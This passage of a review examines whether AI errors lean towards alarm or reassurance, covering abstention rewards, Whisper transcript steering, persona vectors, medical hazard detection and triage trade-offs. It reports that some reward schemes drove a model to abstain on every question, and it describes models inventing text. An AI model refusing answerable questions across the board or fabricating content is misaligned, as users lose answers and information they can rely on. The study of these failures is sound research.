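That is better than −3 but worse than 0. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy guessed more often and the second abstained more often.

Many training methods generate several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. *TruthRL* (2025) points out that this comparison does not favour abstaining over fabricating if both score −1. If abstentions score 0 instead, the comparison favours them over fabrications.

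Scoring abstentions above wrong answers can also make a model abstain too often. Early in training, a model may get a hard question wrong every time it tries to answer, so any abstention scores above average. *KARL* (2026) found that this can drive a model to abstain on everything. All its responses then earn the same score, so further training has no better response to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors.

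Results vary widely between models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a small reward for "I don't know" cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers to medical multiple-choice questions from 32.5% to 10.3%, while the model abstained on 41% of the questions. The same reward made another small model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstain on every question. The method didn't work on open-ended questions, mainly because the untrained models said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

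*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a different reward to make it express uncertainty instead of giving wrong answers. Afterwards, the model abstained on 55.2% of one set of factual questions and 27.5% of a set of difficult science questions. The number of correct answers fell by less than 15%.

None of these results shows whether the remaining errors lean differently. Suppose Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers had been about the severity of patients' conditions. Out of 1,000 answers, 325 would have been wrong before training. If 200 of those were too severe and 125 too mild, the net lean (the difference divided by the total number of errors) would be 0.23. The 103 errors left after training could all be too severe or all too mild, so the lean could be anywhere from −1 to +1, depending on which kind of error the model had been more confident about. Researchers could measure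 the change by scoring the severity of the wrong answers before and after training.

The effect of abstaining also depends on what happens next. If a triage system passes uncertain cases to a nurse, the nurse's judgement determines the direction of any error. If it only tells patients that it can't assess them, some who have an emergency may stay at home.

Penalties that depend on the direction of an error have a more predictable effect. *CRS-Triage* (2026) describes a system for sorting emergency patients, trained with different penalties for overrating and underrating their urgency. In two sets of hospital records, raising the relative penalty for underrating consistently reduced that error and increased overrating. The developers chose a ratio of three to one. With equal penalties, the share of patients whose urgency was underrated rose above the original 9.6%.

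This is direct evidence that unequal penalties in training can set the direction of errors. It doesn't show that the makers of commercial chatbots use such penalties, or that a penalty applied to a fixed set of urgency levels would also change what a model invents in open text.

### Removing Whisper's inventions

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity while it runs. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) uses this approach to reduce the text Whisper invents when nobody is speaking.

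Researchers recorded the activity of the part of Whisper that writes the transcript, using clips without speech. They compared clips for which Whisper invented text with clips for which it correctly wrote nothing, and identified a few directions in which the activity differed most. They then subtracted the activity along those directions as Whisper ran. To protect the transcription of real speech, their preferred version does this only when Whisper gives at least a small probability that nobody is speaking.

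With the large version of Whisper, this change cut the share of clips with invented text from 44.3% to 8.4% in one collection of everyday sounds and from 76.1% to 2.7% in a collection of urban noise. However, the system rejected 1.4% to 2.9% of recordings of real speech, up from almost none. Applying the change to every recording removed more invented text but rejected 10% to 11% of the speech.

The method raises the probability Whisper assigns to a clip containing no speech, so its effect also depends on how high that probability must be before Whisper discards a transcript. The table shows this trade-off for the medium-sized version.

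| Probability of no speech needed to discard | Clips without speech that still produce text | Speech recordings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.9% | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| 0.6 (default) | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| 0.7 | 7.9% | 4.8% |

At the default setting without the intervention, the figures were 29.5% and 0.1%. The intervention therefore replaces many inventions, and some real speech, with silence. In a recording of a medical consultation, the lost speech could include a patient's only mention of chest pain.

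A separate speech detector did almost as well with fewer side effects, though it requires running a second system. It left invented text in 5.2% of clips on average, compared with 4.1% for the preferred version of the intervention on the large model, and it rejected none of the speech recordings.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala did not measure how severe the remaining inventions were. In one comparison, they tested a filter that deletes common invented phrases. It reduced the share of clips with invented text only from 44.3% to 38.8% in the first collection and from 76.1% to 75.4% in the second. Whisper's most common inventions are mostly bland, such as "thank you", so the filter removes dull errors first. The remaining inventions could then be more dramatic on average, even though Whisper's tendency to invent hasn't changed.

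### Steering towards alarm or reassurance

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced "persona vectors" in 2025 to adjust traits such as sycophancy and hallucination in language models. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, they had the model write responses that showed it and responses that did not, then subtracted the model's average internal activity for the second set from its average for the first. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activity as it writes should strengthen the trait.

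Exaggeration responded most strongly to steering in both models, and hallucination was among the five most responsive traits in Qwen. Two traits of a simulated clinician involve nearly opposite errors about severity, namely treating ordinary experiences as illness and reassuring a patient too early. Zeng and colleagues report that steering could strengthen both of these, along with the other eight clinician traits that a psychologist had judged undesirable. There seems to be an exception, however, because they also list one clinician trait in each model as resistant, and it would have to be one of the ten.

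If both traits respond, the same technique can push a model towards alarm or reassurance. That would show that a model is capable of both, but not which one affects its ordinary errors. The study's evidence about causes is also limited because it did not compare the vectors with random ones of the same size, and because gpt-oss-20b scored the responses, including its own.

It also mainly tested the effects of strengthening a trait. A more useful experiment would subtract the exaggeration vector while a model fills in the accountant's missing years. If the model still invented events but included fewer suspensions, exaggeration would be a plausible cause of its tendency toward suspensions. Adjusting several traits at once may be harder. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen with pairs of general traits, 40 of the 171 pairs substantially weakened both traits.

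In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use steering to make Qwen 2.5 7B miss fewer medical hazards. Their 400 cases included 144 hazards, such as overdoses and dangerous drug interactions, and the model detected 65 of them. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity did far better, ranking a random hazard above a random harmless case 98% of the time.

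One experiment steered the model towards the pattern of activity that accompanied its correct detections. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses but lost 4 of the 65 correct detections. At a standard strength, it corrected five misses and lost five detections. A similar method that changed individual features of the model's activity had no effect. In another model, turning off concepts related to hazards corrected 17 misses but lost 25 detections, and turning off random concepts did about as well.

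Basu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes knowledge that its replies don't reflect, but their study design probably exaggerates this gap. Doctors wrote half the cases, and 66% of those were hazards. The other half were real patient messages, and only 6% of those were hazards. A classifier that only detected which cases doctors had written would rank a hazard above a harmless case about 83% of the time. Their software also checked the model's replies for keywords and missed some suitable advice. An improved version of the software raised the measured share of hazards detected before steering from 45% to 73%.

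Basu and colleagues' main comparison also leaves out new false alarms among the 256 harmless cases. Steering might have helped the model recognise hazards, or it might have made the model more likely to flag any case, hazardous or not. Without the false alarms, readers can't tell from the results how far the direction of the model's errors changed. Basu and colleagues suggest using the internal classifier as a separate monitor that flags cases for a person to review. Developers would then again have to choose a threshold for the classifier's score.

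### Changing the training data

Kang and colleagues' other experiments give the clearest evidence that data can set the direction of guesses. They suspected that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions with the kinds of answers it saw for unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning, and they tested this by changing only those fine-tuning answers.

In one experiment, two copies of Llama 2 7B were fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. In the first copy's training data, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The second copy's data had the same even spread for familiar questions, but the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both copies usually answered familiar test questions correctly. As the test questions became less familiar, the first copy's guesses approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second copy's approached half B and half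 C.

Kang and colleagues then trained models to judge whether an answer to a question was correct. Half the answers to familiar questions were correct. For unfamiliar questions, one model saw only correct answers and the other saw only wrong ones. When tested on new unfamiliar questions, the first model increasingly accepted answers and the second increasingly rejected them, whether or not the answers were correct, so their errors went in opposite directions.

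Kang and colleagues used this result to improve biographies and plot summaries. A reward model that scores unfamiliar claims too highly will reward a language model for inventing details. They therefore trained a reward model to give such claims lower scores, using text written by Llama 2 7B, the model on which they had also based the reward model. Subjects that were unfamiliar to the reward model were thus unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B, so most of the examples about them contained false claims and had low scores.

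| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| With a standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| With the sceptical reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the sceptical reward model left out more details when it knew little. When asked about the television series *Sam and Friends*, it described a series of short films featuring puppets, while the model with only supervised fine-tuning invented a yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The answer with the invented characters is more detailed but no more alarming, and the study did not score severity.

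A researcher could test whether these findings extend to the severity of errors by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same biographies of well-known people but different biographies of obscure ones. The obscure people's biographies would include many suspensions for the first copy and mostly ordinary work for the second. If the first copy then invented more suspensions for new obscure people than the second, a fairly small amount of fine-tuning data could explain a tendency toward alarming errors. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this would happen, but they involve letters and true-or-false judgements, which are much simpler than invented life events.

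These experiments changed the fine-tuning data, so they don't test whether published text causes a model's lean during pretraining. The most direct test would be to pretrain several small models on collections that differ only in how often they report serious events. Suppose suspensions appear in 10% of the accountants' biographies in one collection and 30% in another. If the models learn this rate and sample from it, those trained on the first collection should invent a suspension in about 10% of new biographies, and those trained on the second in about 30%. If the two rates were nearly the same, reporting bias would be a poor explanation for the lean. Testing the models again after identical preference tuning would show whether the difference remained.

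### The danger of milder errors

When emergencies are rare, a change can make a system more accurate and its errors more balanced while also making it more dangerous. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have an emergency, and a triage system misses one of them and raises 200 false alarms. Its developer adjusts it to raise fewer alarms, and it now misses five emergencies and raises 20 false alarms. Accuracy rises from 79.9% to 97.5%, and the net lean (false alarms minus misses, divided by all errors) falls from 0.99 to 0.60. But the system now misses half the emergencies. Because the change adds four misses and removes 180 false alarms, it does more harm than good if a miss is more than 45 times as bad as a false alarm.

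ChatGPT Health shows that this is a practical concern, since it made few unnecessary referrals to hospital but missed about half the emergencies.

If a system misses one emergency in ten, a test with only ten emergencies will show no misses about 35% of the time. Developers who want to reduce false alarms therefore need to test on many emergencies and report misses separately from overall accuracy. Yamin and colleagues also recommend that a system ask which mistakes matter most if it hasn't been told, or openly apply a default that puts safety first.

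Making fabrications milder has a similar risk. If a model that writes medical notes invented fewer diagnoses but more often wrote "no chest pain" without evidence, its notes would be less alarming, but a doctor could miss a heart attack. A blank entry would at least show the doctor that someone still needs to ask the patient.
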